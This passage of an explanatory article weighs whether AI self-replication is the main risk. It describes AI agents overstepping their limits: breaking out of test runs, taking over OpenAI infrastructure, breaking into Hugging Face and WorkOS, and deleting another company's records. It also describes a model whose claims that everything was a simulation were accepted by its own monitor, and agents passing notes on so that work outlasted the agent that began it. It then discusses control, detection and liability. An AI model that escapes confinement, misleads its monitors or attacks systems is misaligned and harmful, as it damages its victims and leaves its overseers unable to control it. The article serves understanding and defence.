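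All these agents depended on test runs that AI companies and their partners had set up, and they stopped when the runs ended. People who think replication is the real danger can point to this as evidence that an operator can switch off a system that stays where it is. In their view, replication makes the loss of control lasting, because copies on other people's machines keep running after the operator shuts down the original.

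The more copies of a program are running, the harder it is to remove them all. Suppose each copy runs on a machine with a different owner, and each owner independently has a 98 percent chance of removing it. The chance of removing every copy is about 82 percent for ten copies but only 13 percent for 100. If the surviving copies can spread, the owners have to start again.

A panel of scientists that advises the United Nations defines loss of control as when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says such events are already happening, and cites the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The agents escaped OpenAI's direction and constraints, but OpenAI could stop them once it knew about them. It later locked away the weights of the model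 mainly responsible, which it could not have done with copies on strangers' servers. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) similarly distinguishes breaking out of confinement and into other systems, which AI systems have already done, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

This argument also assumes that somebody knows there is a reason to use the off switch. Eight days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's alarm. In Anthropic's January case, the run lasted no more than 34 hours, but about seven months passed before anyone found out. A system that did all its harm in a day and a half would not have needed copies to avoid being switched off first.

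Detection is improving, but the response may still be too slow to stop a system that has already chosen its target. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most serious alarms, staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In one attack with ARTEX, Help Net Security reports, an agent went from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes.

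Switching a system off also doesn't undo what it has done. Hugging Face could revoke stolen credentials, but nobody can make stolen information secret again. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked could recover its deleted records only if it had backed them up.

A project can also continue after the agent that began it has stopped. OpenAI erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, but agents in new tests had set up another board by 8 July. The agent that started the main board later handed its notes to a new agent, which had the same task and a much larger computing budget and went on to direct hundreds of others. As long as a company keeps launching agents that can find such notes, work can continue without any agent copying itself. The company can still end the work by stopping the launches.

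The argument is weaker when operators don't want to stop. The people using Cairn ran it from a server in Hong Kong, and their victims couldn't turn it off. People can also make a program impossible to recall by copying it themselves. ARTEX had no ability to replicate, but by the time its author withdrew the code, after reports that criminals were using it, others had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

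Serious or even lasting harm does not require replication. Replication matters most when the operator notices the problem and wants to end it, because copies elsewhere may then be the only obstacle. That was OpenAI's position from 20 July.

### Which defenses fit which harms

Epidemic defenses suit harms that grow with the number of infected machines. Botnets can send larger floods of traffic as they add machines, and worms such as WannaCry encrypt every computer they reach. These defenses can also keep the number of copies small enough for people to remove them all, and isolation can stop agents from recruiting one another. In each case, a successful defense lowers the number of hosts or participants.

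When one agent can do the damage, defenders have to limit what it can access and do. The evidence that this works is fairly good for models that companies run themselves. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same kind of exercise, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's claims that everything was a simulation.

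These limits do little about models that anyone can download. Cairn's standard instructions already forbade the model to refuse, and the attackers added a false claim that they had permission. The two model families they used, GLM and DeepSeek, did not refuse. The remaining protection was the victims' own defenses. Palo Alto Networks concluded that AI had made attacks more numerous but not more sophisticated, so patching, careful control of accounts and removing exposed services still worked.

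Owners of critical machines should also plan for protection to fail. A tested backup or a spare system limits the loss whether the cause is a planning AI, a blind worm or a badly installed router. In the example of the two worms, a spare that cut the cost of losing the critical machine from $50 million to $1 million would prevent 98 percent of the targeted worm's damage without stopping any infections.

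Legal accountability applies to the people who build, run and test AI systems. According to Tribune Online, the developer, the company providing the computers, the business using the agent and the end user might each be liable, and there is no clear rule for dividing the blame. A break-in at WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, shows how hard it can be to assign blame. A researcher was using ARTEX to test AI models when an agent left the test environment and took customer data from WorkOS. The researcher had not intended this, someone else had written ARTEX, and WorkOS admitted security failings of its own.

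The law could also require companies to look for incidents and report them. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, after a competitor's disclosure, and two of the organizations it contacted would not have known about the break-ins if it hadn't. In October it also gave six METR employees access similar to its own risk staff's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Other developers can decline to search their records or grant such access.
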